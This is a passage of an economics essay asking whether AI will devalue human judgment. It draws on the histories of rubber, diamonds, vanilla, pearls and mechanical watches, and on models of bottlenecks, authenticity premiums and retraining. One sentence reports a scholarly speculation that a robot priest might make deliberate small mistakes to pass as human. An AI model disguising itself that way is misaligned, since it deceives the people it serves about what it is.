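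The timing also suggests that oil was not the main cause. Oil prices rose sharply in 1973 and 1979, but natural rubber's share was still about a third or less at the end of the 1970s. Oil became much cheaper in 1986 and stayed fairly cheap through the 1990s, yet natural rubber's share climbed to about 40%. Radial tyres fit this pattern better, since they spread first to cars and then to trucks over several decades. They can't account for the whole rise, because the collapse of Soviet industry after 1991 also removed a large user of synthetic rubber, and Asia's growth added many trucks.

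Cheap synthetic rubber probably helped natural rubber a little by making tyres and driving cheaper, but natural rubber sales grew mostly because the world became richer and bought more vehicles. Growers would not have benefited from those purchases if engineers had found a good way to build heavy tyres without natural rubber.

### Mukunda's argument and the O-ring model

Mukunda's column in The Japan Times used the example of rubber to question Citrini's inference that human intelligence would lose most of its value. In Mukunda's reading, the inference assumes that intelligence is the rate-limiting step in economic activity, the slow step that holds up the others. Mukunda noted that this was not a fringe view, since Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, International Monetary Fund head Kristalina Georgieva and computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had all warned that AI would destroy jobs.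 Mukunda replied that the outcome depends on choices, which the history of earlier synthetics should inform.

The radial tyre supports this reply, but it also suggests that the outcome may be hard to plan. Its designers wanted a tyre that lasted longer and held the road better, and the construction they chose happened to need tree rubber. Companies that reorganise work around AI may likewise raise or lower the demand for human judgment without intending to.

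Citrini's inference also has a gap. Speeding up the slowest step in a process makes some other step the slowest, and whoever controls that step can become more valuable. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the value of a job's output depends on the quality of each step, all multiplied together.

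Suppose an insurance investigation has ten steps, each with a quality of 0.90, and perfect work would be worth $100,000. The actual value is 0.90¹⁰ × $100,000, or about $35,000. If the investigator improves the tenth step, an interview with the claimant, from 0.90 to 0.95, the gain is

0.05 × 0.90⁹ × $100,000 ≈ $1,900

AI then raises the other nine steps to 0.99. The same improvement in the interview is now worth

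0.05 × 0.99⁹ × $100,000 ≈ $4,600

which is about 2.4 times as much. The interview has not changed, but mistakes elsewhere no longer waste so much of its value. If the steps simply added up, better machines would leave the value of a good interview where it was.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied this model to AI. They are two of the three economists who had earlier divided decisions into prediction and judgment. Their version adds the worker's time. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the mechanism for a worker who divides a fixed number of hours equally among n tasks, with the quality of each task proportional to the time spent on it. If machines take over k of the tasks, the worker can spend all the hours on the rest. Output rises when

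machine quality > worker's old quality × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

With five of ten tasks automated, the machine needs to be only half as good as the worker was, because the worker now has twice as long for each remaining task. With nine automated, the machine must reach about 77% of the worker's old quality. Gans and Goldfarb called this reallocation of time a "focus" mechanism and found that it can raise workers' income under partial automation. They also concluded that the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks in a job that a machine could do, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

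The assumption about time is generous, because a lawyer with twice as long to prepare a witness will probably do it better, but not twice as well, and in some tasks an extra hour adds nothing. The multiplication is easier to defend, because one disastrous clause makes an otherwise good contract bad.

### Who gains from the remaining step

A step can become more valuable without the people who do it being paid more. If almost anyone could interview the claimant, the insurer would pay the going rate and its owners or customers would get the gain. To earn more, the worker needs a skill that few others have.

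The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson studied how automation affects such skills by tracking the average level of expertise in more than 300 occupations between 1980 and 2018, MIT Sloan reported. When automation removed an occupation's simpler tasks, the work became more specialised and wages tended to rise, but employment fell. When it removed the expert tasks, more people could do the job, so employment rose and wages tended to fall. Thompson gave the example of taxi drivers, who needed a detailed knowledge of local streets until satellite navigation let many more people do the work for lower pay.

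Natural rubber kept the most demanding uses, and a profession that kept only its most demanding work would become smaller and better paid. But AI may not take over the easy parts of a job first. It can already produce difficult proofs. In a clinic, an AI system might make the diagnosis and leave the staff to explain it and book the next appointment. The clinic would still need people, but the skill that used to earn a doctor's salary would no longer be scarce.

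Employment also depends on how much more customers buy when a service gets cheaper. In an example from Imas, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. The firm needs only one worker if customers still want ten calculators a day, but it hires more workers if the lower price raises demand more than tenfold. Demand for legal advice might grow a lot if it got cheaper, because many people now go without it, whereas few companies want more than one annual audit.

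### Weak links in the whole economy

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy, where the least productive essential tasks are weak links that limit total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of these weak links.

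Suppose the elasticity of substitution σ between different kinds of work is 0.5, so that none of them can easily make up for a shortage of another. If AI makes some of this work unlimited and free, and that work used to account for a fraction s of the economy's income, total output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s).

| Share of income from work that becomes unlimited | Total output, times old level |
|---|---|
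| 2% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The large gains come at the bottom of the table, where almost nothing is still scarce. At every stage, all income goes to the work that is still scarce, because nobody pays for what is unlimited and free. If only people can do that work, they receive the income from a much larger economy.

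Computers offer some evidence that human judgment will last alongside AI. Computing power has become enormously cheaper since 1985, and almost every business uses it, yet information technology has stayed below 5% of US output by value. Jones and Tonetti built a model on such evidence in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) and found that machines' productivity at individual tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helped mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. It accounted for around half of past economic growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a conversation with the two economists.

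When they used the model to forecast growth, the weak links slowed it down. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their forecast that output would be 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion in growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, machines improve at the pace of computer chips in every task, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30% by then, thinking that machines will take over the remaining tasks much sooner than Jones allows.

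Both sides can use the same equations. Restrepo also models bottlenecks, but reaches the opposite conclusion about labour's share by assuming that machines will eventually do some of the work in every one. The two sides disagree about how long the last bottlenecks will resist automation. Past growth rates are weak evidence on this, because no earlier machine could learn new tasks by reading about them.

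### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on slow institutions

Some expect human judgment and AI to coexist for a long time because people and organisations adapt slowly, a reason that has little to do with the quality of human thought. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

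The three researchers place themselves between two groups. One expects superintelligence to overcome every social obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI executives and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and tries to make the technology fit them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck and look for ways to speed them up, such as testing drugs in computer simulations. They want institutions to change, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

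They also dispute the forecast that AI will soon automate AI research. Most tests of progress use tasks whose success is easy to check, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These trials are more direct evidence about judgment than a mathematical proof is, because the agents had to choose a worthwhile question. But the trials cover only the agents of 2026, and the researchers plan to repeat them as models improve.

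Reports from companies support the claim about organisations. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that executives at a manufacturer, a software firm, a consultancy and a bank all described the same pattern. A few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier, but no company-wide boom followed. The teams intruded on other departments' work and set off political fights. Mollick blames much of this on AI systems that serve one person at a time, so that a company of 10,000 people has 10,000 private accounts.

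Slow institutions protect human judgment less securely than molecular structure protected natural rubber. Getting better at using synthetic rubber didn't change the natural molecule, but organisations can change their habits as they learn to use AI, and new companies can start without the old habits. If Kapoor and colleagues succeed in speeding up institutional reform, people and machines could share the work for a shorter time.

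### Whether the last human step will stay human

Every version of the bottleneck argument needs people to keep doing at least one essential step. One objection is that firms will automate that step too, since in the O-ring model automating a task saves more when machines already do the others. Imas imagines that automating any task costs $10 million. A firm that employs 200 people at $80,000 each spends $16 million a year on them. If their job has twenty tasks of equal length and machines do none of them, automating one frees a twentieth of their time, worth $800,000 a year, so the investment takes more than twelve years to pay back. If machines already do the other nineteen, automating the last one saves the whole $16 million a year, and the investment pays back in less than eight months.

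A reader of the essay concluded that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable until they suddenly stopped being valuable. This is consistent with Gans and Goldfarb's finding that firms may have to automate several tasks together, so adoption comes in jumps even when the machines improve smoothly. If so, rising pay in a profession is poor evidence that it is safe. Higher pay may even attract the investment that ends the profession, as a high silk price attracted investment in rayon.

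Firms can also give AI a step that people still do better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model jobs as sequences of steps, where a firm can give AI an unbroken chain of them. Suppose a person can do the middle step of three for $4, while AI's version costs $6, including the cost of its extra mistakes. If briefing the person and passing the work back costs another $5, the firm saves $3 by letting AI do all three. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues found that AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighbouring ones. Being better at a step may therefore protect people less when machines already do the steps around it.

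Natural rubber survived a similar threat from synthetic polyisoprene, partly because it never became expensive enough to make a perfect copy worth the cost. Anderson's price band limited what growers could earn, and many are still poor. If human judgment survives in the same way, the price of the closest machine substitute will limit what people can charge for it, much as computing costs limit wages in Restrepo's model.

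The objection may still be wrong about speed. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn from the data that production generates, and shows when it ends up partly or fully automated. Even in the fully automated case, the last stage is slow, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law. In the simplest power law, the share halves each time the elapsed time doubles. If people did half of all tasks ten years into the process, they would do a quarter after twenty years, an eighth after forty and a sixteenth after eighty. People would still have work for several generations, but in the same model output grows explosively while wages stagnate in the long run.

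## The case that people will pay for human judgment because it is human

Restrepo's model allows for patients who value a human touch, but it assumes that enough computing can always make up for a machine's lack of one. Some economists reject that assumption. They think buyers often care who made a product or decision, as well as how good it is, and that a machine can't supply a human origin however well it performs. If so, no amount of computing could replicate some kinds of human work.

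Art buyers care about origin. In Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, the economist Adam Ozimek recalls a painting that sold for $2 million as a Picasso and turned out in 2008 to be a forgery. The owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect visual replica. An authenticity premium is the extra amount buyers pay because of where or whom something comes from. People who expect such premiums to protect human judgment can accept everything the replacement view claims about machines' abilities, because their argument depends only on enough buyers continuing to care about origin.

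Sellers of diamonds, vanilla, pearls and watches have all faced substitutes that did the same job about as well or better, but some sellers were much more successful than others at charging extra for their product's origin.

### Laboratory-grown diamonds

A laboratory-grown diamond is chemically and visually identical to a mined one and takes weeks to make. Dyers bought indigo for its colour and readily switched to the factory version. Couples buy an engagement ring largely for what it means, so mined diamonds should have been harder to replace than natural indigo.

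Most American couples now choose a lab-grown diamond for an engagement ring. According to Rapaport's *Lab-Grown ‘Taking Over’ Engagement-Ring Spending*, 61% of those surveyed by the wedding company The Knot picked one as their centre stone in 2025, up 239% from 2020, which implies a share of about 18% that year. *Lab-grown diamonds reach 51% of new engagement rings in 2026* (Lemick, 2026) bases its figure on appraisals collected by the jewellery insurer BriteCo. The two figures come from different groups of buyers, so the lower 2026 figure doesn't mean that couples are going back to mined stones.

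Price explains much of the switch to laboratory-grown diamonds. Trivedi (2026), in *Diamond prices fall to two-decade low as lab-grown stones reshape market*, reported that wholesale prices for laboratory stones had fallen more than 75% since 2022 and that the stones usually sold for 70–85% less than natural ones. The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges* cites a 96% fall since 2020. Shop prices can't have fallen that far, because at the current discount this would mean laboratory stones cost more than mined ones in 2020.

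Natural stones became cheaper too. Randall's *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* (2026) reported that prices had fallen 51% from their post-pandemic peak. Diamond World's *Diamond Prices Hit Two-Decade Low as Lab-Grown Supply Reshapes Market* reported wholesale prices 30–40% below their 2021 peaks. Biesheuvel's *Diamond demand is falling so fast* (2023) reported that the mining company De Beers was already cutting some prices by more than 40% that year. In July 2026, De Beers suspended production at South Africa's biggest diamond mine, according to SBS News' *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026).

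Whether the premium for natural diamonds is holding depends on how we measure it. A one-carat natural diamond averaged about $4,200 in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Natural Diamonds Hit Century Lows*. At a discount of 70–85%, a similar laboratory stone would cost between $630 and $1,260, so a buyer pays roughly $3,000 or more for the natural stone's origin. As a multiple of the laboratory price, the premium has grown since 2022, because laboratory prices fell faster. But fewer couples pay it, and miners get much less for each stone than they did, so producers' income can shrink even when the premium per sale is large.

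Natural stones still account for most diamond revenue. National Jeweler's *State of the Majors 2026* (2026) reports that laboratory-grown stones make up about 15% of total diamond sales, although they were in just over half of the engagement rings sold in 2025. The market is also splitting in two, and Randall judged mid-range natural stones the most exposed. If human judgment follows this pattern, a celebrated architect may still be able to charge for a personal design, while a competent architect without a reputation may struggle to do so.

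De Beers's chief commercial officer, Mahiar Borhanjoo, blamed the trend on a failure to explain what makes natural diamonds distinct. "We haven't really targeted the consumer for more than a decade," he told National Jeweler. De Beers had spent much of the twentieth century advertising diamonds as a symbol of lasting love, so he may be right that advertising matters. But buyers can also attach meaning to the substitute. In The Knot's survey, 40% of couples said it was important to them that their stone was laboratory-grown.

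### Vanilla and pearls

Farmers grow much more vanilla now than they did in 1874, when the German chemists Ferdinand Tiemann and Wilhelm Haarmann synthesized vanillin, the main flavour compound in the bean. Less than 1% of the world's vanillin now comes from beans, which is below the 5% line for full displacement, but the market for flavourings has grown enough to more than make up for the lost share.

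Synthetic vanillin costs roughly $10 to $15 a kilogram. Cured beans are about 2% vanillin, so it takes 50 kilograms of beans to get a kilogram of vanillin. At $50 a kilogram, a fairly low price for beans, that costs $2,500, or about 200 times as much as the synthetic. In 2018 beans briefly reached about $600 a kilogram, which made their vanillin at least 2,000 times as expensive as the synthetic. Some of that premium pays for flavour, since beans contain many other aromatic compounds. People can often taste these in ice cream, but mostly can't in biscuits, because heat drives many of them off.

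Labelling rules help to preserve the premium for natural vanilla. In the United States, a manufacturer can sell a product simply as "vanilla ice cream" only if the flavour comes from vanilla beans. If artificial flavour predominates, the label must state this. Laboratories can check the claim because vanilla orchids contain carbon isotopes in different proportions from the raw materials of most synthetic vanillin. Shoppers can therefore trust the carton for the flavour's origin, even if they could never identify it by taste.

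The rules also let manufacturers call vanillin a natural flavour, though not vanilla, when microbes make it from ferulic acid in rice bran. This vanillin sells for many times the price of ordinary synthetic vanillin, so some of the money that shoppers pay for naturalness goes to factories. A firm could similarly sell advice as "reviewed by a human" after having one person glance at thousands of machine-written reports.

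Natural pearls had a stronger position than vanilla but still lost it. Before the First World War they were among the most expensive jewels, and in 1917 the jeweller Cartier acquired its Fifth Avenue mansion for $100 and a double-strand pearl necklace valued at $1 million. By then Japanese growers, led commercially by Kokichi Mikimoto, had learned to start a pearl by putting a bead and a piece of tissue into an oyster, which then coated the bead with ordinary nacre. London dealers denounced these cultured pearls as fakes in 1921, but Mikimoto fought the charge in the Paris courts and won.

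Prices of natural pearls collapsed around 1930, and pearl diving, until then the main export trade of Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, never recovered. The Depression was partly to blame, since it hurt sales of every luxury, but diamonds recovered afterward and natural pearls did not. Cartier's necklace sold for only about $150,000 at auction in 1957. Today nearly all the pearls in shops are cultured, and most people who wear them think of them as real pearls. A small auction trade in old natural pearls survives, with very high prices for the best. From the 1920s, dealers could use X-rays to prove that a pearl was natural, but most buyers stopped thinking the difference mattered.

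### The recovery of mechanical watches

Mechanical watches show that a premium can appear after a substitute has taken over the market, although they are an older technology rather than a natural product. Seiko sold the first quartz wristwatch in 1969. A cheap quartz watch may drift by 15 seconds a month, while many mechanical watches drift that much in two or three days. The Swiss watch industry employed about 90,000 people in 1970 and about 30,000 by the mid-1980s.

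*Technology Reemergence* (2019), by Ryan Raffaelli of Harvard Business School, covers the Swiss mechanical watch industry from 1970 to 2008. In the early 1980s collectors began to bid for old mechanical watches at auction, which suggested to makers that people still valued the mechanism. Jean-Claude Biver, who had bought the dormant name Blancpain, advertised that the firm had never made a quartz watch and never would. Watchmakers began to sell mechanical watches on craftsmanship, heritage and status instead of accuracy, and sales revived. By 2008 Switzerland again led the world in watch exports by value.

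Mechanical watches now account for more than four fifths of the value of Swiss watch exports, but well under half of the units. The industry employs about 65,000 people, so it has regained a bit more than half of the jobs it lost. Few of the watchmakers dismissed in the 1970s benefited, because the revival took a decade or more to start.

### When a premium lasts

These histories suggest that a lasting premium needs proof of origin, a way for buyers to see it, and a meaning or status that they attach to that origin.

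| Original | Proof of origin | How buyers see it | What the origin means to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined diamonds | Laboratory instruments | Only on a certificate | Romance and rarity, now weaker |
| Vanilla beans | Isotope tests | On the label | Naturalness |
| Natural pearls | X-rays | Only on a certificate | Little, except to collectors |
| Mechanical watches | Maker's name and mechanism | On the wrist | Craft and status |

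Proof matters because a premium attracts impostors. Suppose clients would pay $50 extra for a report that a person really wrote, and a person's report costs $30 more to produce. If clients think the claim is true with probability p, they will pay at most p × $50 extra. Honest sellers cover their costs only when

p × $50 ≥ $30

so p has to be at least 60%. False claims lower p. Once it falls below 60%, honest sellers leave, which makes the remaining claims even less believable.

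People often can't tell by looking whether a person made a picture. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a person or by AI. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People were also 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made when it was their favourite, after controlling for differences between people and between pictures. In every group, including people who strongly disliked AI art, at least a third named an AI-made favourite that they believed a person had made. In a market without reliable labels, sellers of AI pictures could collect much of the premium for human work.

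Onlookers matter when people buy for status. A large diamond used to show that someone had spent a lot of money, but now it may be a cheap laboratory-grown stone. SBS News described ring owners asking "Does this look too big?" on social media.

It is hard to prove that a judgment was made by a human. A patient can see that a doctor is human, but not whether the doctor weighed the case or read out a machine's recommendation. That may be enough for some buyers, if they wanted a person to listen and take responsibility. Buyers who wanted human thinking will find it harder to verify than a diamond's origin. Intellectual property law might help in creative work, since Purdue University describes research suggesting that a patent or copyright tied to human involvement could also certify that involvement.

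The person who cares about origin must also be the person who pays. A loan applicant may prefer a human decision, but the bank chooses who makes it. Unless applicants switch lenders or a rule requires a human decision, loan officers earn nothing from that preference. Patients choosing a private therapist can much more easily pay for what they want.

### Work that people want from people

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, used the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that survive automation because employers want to hire humans, even though machines could do the work better and more cheaply. Their examples were priests, judges and lawmakers. They argued that such jobs depend on our being able to tell people from machines, on our still preferring people when machines have an equal or better record, and on people having enough income to pay for human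 services.

Korinek and Juelfs gave reasons to doubt the first two. A robot priest with a deep understanding of people might pass for human, perhaps by making small mistakes on purpose. An artificial judge might be more accurate and more humane than a person, and insisting on a human judge could come to seem "brutish". The pearl trade supports their point that preferences can change, since buyers gave up a strong attachment to natural origin within about a generation. But a judge differs from a pearl because people may think only a fellow citizen has the right to punish them, however accurate the machine.

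Ozimek is more hopeful that people will keep paying for a human touch. The player piano appeared in 1895 and recordings at about the same time, yet the United States now has more than 200,000 working musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payment for over a decade, and still employ 1.9 million waiters. The waiters are weaker evidence than the musicians, because waiters also bring the food, which tablets can't do. One reader pointed out that since 1900 the US population has grown about four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person as there were then. Ozimek conceded that lower cost or higher quality can outweigh people's wish for a human touch, as happened with the musicians who accompanied silent films.

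Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, predicted that a "relational sector" would grow as AI made other things cheap. This sector includes teaching, therapy, hospitality, handmade goods, and other goods and services where the person providing them is part of the value. Imas traced much of this value to exclusivity, because people want things more when others want them and can't have them. In an experiment with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a randomly chosen group wouldn't be allowed to get it.

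Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints described as human-made or AI-made. People bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but only 21% more for an AI-made print. They seemed to feel that AI could always make another. If the same is true of advice, a client may value an hour with a busy expert partly because nobody else can have that hour.

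### What buyers pay in experiments

When researchers ask people about human and AI work, most say they prefer the human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped write it. But people can state a preference without spending anything, and experiments in which they spend real money or effort give much less support to the idea that they will pay more for human work.

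In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market for simple computer games, with 1,025 participants in three studies. Human designers improved a basic game over three rounds with an AI coding agent. For the competing games, a language model wrote one design idea and sent it to the same agent, without testing the result. Buyers stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the basic one. A random price decided whether they bought it, so they had no reason to misstate their limit.

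In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. Professionals from creative industries did better than amateurs but still trailed the AI by 0.16 standard deviations. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs had predicted that their own games would earn 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more.

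Labeling each game with its designer made no detectable difference to what buyers paid. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones when buyers didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they correctly recalled the designer of 92.8% of the games. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human-designed games either.

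This is good evidence that a label alone may not create a premium, but it came from a product that could offer buyers almost no meaning or status. Buyers played alone for about a minute and never met the designer. AI also helped make the "human" games, so nobody was choosing between a handmade game and an automated one. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves doubted how far the result extends to markets with superstars, and thought familiarity between maker and customer might matter more than disclosure.

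Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found a similar gap between opinions and spending. They gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI work and asked how much money or effort they would give to read the rest. The AI label lowered ratings of the story but did not change how long people spent reading it or how much they would give to continue.

In music, by contrast, listeners in a 2024 experiment (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) preferred AI songs to human ones overall, but were less willing to pay for a song once they knew that AI had made it. Pop listeners accounted for most of the drop, perhaps because pop fans often follow a singer as well as a song. In an earlier experiment with electronic dance music, labelling the music as AI-made did not lower listeners' ratings.

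The evidence is thinner for advice. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports the most that people said they would pay each month for AI agents in different areas of life. The median was $8.99 for workplace support, $5 for help with health or personal finance, $3 for travel planning, and $2 for mental health and emotional support. Low offers for AI don't by themselves show that people would pay more for a human. People may want another person when they are distressed, but few think travel planning requires one, and its median was almost as low.

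### Whether spending on human work will grow

Even if people continue to pay more for human judgment because it is human, this may support few jobs. The economist Philip Trammell noted in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output, and that wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%. Most people who now earn a living from their judgment could not move into a sector of that size.

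Imas answers that spending on human work rises faster than income. If households spend 5% of their income on it, and each 1% rise in income raises that spending by 1.5%, then a tenfold rise in income would multiply the spending by 10^1.5, or about 32, and raise its share of income from 5% to about 16%. There is some evidence for this pattern. Households in the top fifth of US incomes spend about 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, and the ratio is much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. Imas's relational sector is far broader than the arts and already employs nearly 50 million Americans, though many of them do work that customers buy for practical reasons.

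Trammell showed how powerful this effect could be, before arguing against it. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services, and suppose people's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In this model, machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so the preference for people is mild. But the supply of machine goods can grow without limit, while the supply of human services can't, because each person has only so many working hours. As machine goods become more plentiful, an extra one adds so little satisfaction that its price collapses, and people spend most of their money on human services.

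The same formula gives the opposite result if inventors keep creating new kinds of machine goods. Replace the first term with 10M(1 − e^(−K/M)), where M measures the range of goods available and grows as fast as K. With L fixed at 1, and prices in proportion to the satisfaction from one more unit, human services take these shares of spending:

| Machine goods per person (K) | No new kinds of goods | New kinds keep pace |
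|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

History looks more like the right-hand column. Trammell suggested that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. In a reply to Imas, Trammell added that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that societies have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet performers' share of spending is still close to zero. The spending of today's billionaires may therefore be a poor guide to what everyone will buy when they are as rich.

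Human services also take up the customer's time. A passenger who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if it is free, and someone who spends an evening at a concert can't spend it on something else. As machine-made entertainment improves, more people may turn down human performances, even free ones.

Imas replied that labour's share of total income may well fall, and claimed only that human work would remain a substantial part of the economy. The two forecasts are closer than they look, because a small share of a vastly larger economy could still pay good wages. Trammell took no position on whether wages would rise. They do in the simplest models, but Trammell thought they could also fall to zero. Much depends on Korinek and Juelfs's third assumption, that ordinary people have enough income to buy human services from each other. If most income goes to a few owners of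 machines, demand for human work will depend on what those owners want to buy, and Trammell expected wealth to accumulate among people who would rather buy more machines.

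## The case that materials are a poor guide to human work

Writers have used the history of materials to support three different forecasts about human judgment, which is a reason to ask whether it can support any of them. Some of the sceptics' objections suggest that the history is too pessimistic a guide, for example because people can retrain and indigo plants can't. Other objections suggest that it is too optimistic, because a synthetic dye could only do the job of a dye, while AI can do many kinds of work.

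### What workers can do that plants cannot

Unlike rubber trees, workers can learn a new trade, form a union and vote, and they buy much of what the economy produces. But the fair comparison is between workers and growers, who also had a political voice. When American dairy farmers fought margarine, Senator Joseph Quarles of Wisconsin complained to the Senate that "the steer competes with the cow", in a speech that the Science History Institute has dramatised. According to *Et moderne produkt med et tvilsomt rykte* (Østby, 2022), margarine was an immediate success with customers in Norway but not with farmers and dairies. France practically banned its sale from 1897, as Kayser-Bril recounts in *What artificial butter tells us about Artificial Intelligence*. Dairy farmers won more from their governments than office workers have so far.

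The evidence on retraining is fairly encouraging. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) scores 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing a job. The score combines savings, age, the density of the local labour market and how closely workers' skills match those that other jobs need. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million work in occupations that score above the median. Another 6.1 million, mostly secretaries and clerks, work in occupations that score in the bottom quarter. The score does not estimate how likely workers are to be displaced.

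*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took government-funded training with similar people who received only job-search help. Among workers leaving occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised quarterly earnings by about $1,000 before 2020 and about $3,000 by 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving to work less exposed to AI.

Unions have also won some influence. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reports that in 2025 the health company agreed to give unions representing 62,000 workers a say in every stage of choosing and using AI. A Washington bookshop went further, with a contract that bars AI from replacing human labour, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. That contract covers seven people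 and doesn't stop a rival shop from automating and charging less. Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* recommends bargaining across whole sectors, partly because high union membership is sometimes not enough. Employers also resist, as shown by an arbitration ruling covered in Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

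Votes could do more than contracts to protect human work. Fortune (2026) cited a Brookings Institution finding that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024, and suggested that fear of AI might decide the 2026 midterm elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but the publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

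Workers' spending protects their jobs less than it might seem to. Citrini's scenario included what Bordoloi, a critic of the essay, summarised as "Ghost GDP", or growth with no paying customers. Even if firms know that mass layoffs would ruin their own markets, no single firm has much reason to keep an employee for the sake of that employee's spending. Suppose a firm saves $100,000 a year by replacing an employee, who then spends $60,000 less. If a thousandth of that spending used to go to the firm, it loses $60 in sales, and other businesses lose the remaining $59,940. Only a government, or many firms acting by agreement, could take the whole loss into account.

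### Many occupations at once

Landowners in Bihar could switch from indigo to sugar cane, but people who lose office work to AI may find that AI already does the job they want to move to. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of US workers hold jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. If that estimate is right, the history of single products understates how hard it may be for displaced workers to find other work.

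Synthetic chemistry spread beyond dyes, but this took generations. Libby notes in *How synthetic industries replaced natural sources and transformed the world* that the industry that made the first artificial dyes also led to modern drugs, plastics, artificial fibres and synthetic rubber. Factory-made indigo came 28 years after factory-made alizarin, and the American synthetic rubber industry came more than 40 years after that. Each product needed its own chemistry and factories, whereas a new version of a general AI model can reach many occupations in the same month.

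Steam power may therefore be a better precedent than dye. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, distinguishes a better bread oven, which helps only bakers, from a general-purpose technology, which raises productivity throughout the economy. Such a technology first helped hand-loom weavers and then harmed them. The spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheaper, which increased demand for cloth and raised weavers' wages. Then the power loom mechanised weaving itself. Friedrich Engels found weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages, with few other jobs available. As in the O-ring model, rising pay did not mean that the weavers' work was safe.

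Manning and Aguirre's measure of how easily skills transfer shows how hard it is to allow for a technology that affects many occupations at once. For each occupation, they average its similarity to all other occupations:

transferability = sum of [jobs × similarity × (1 + expected growth)] / sum of [jobs × (1 + expected growth)]

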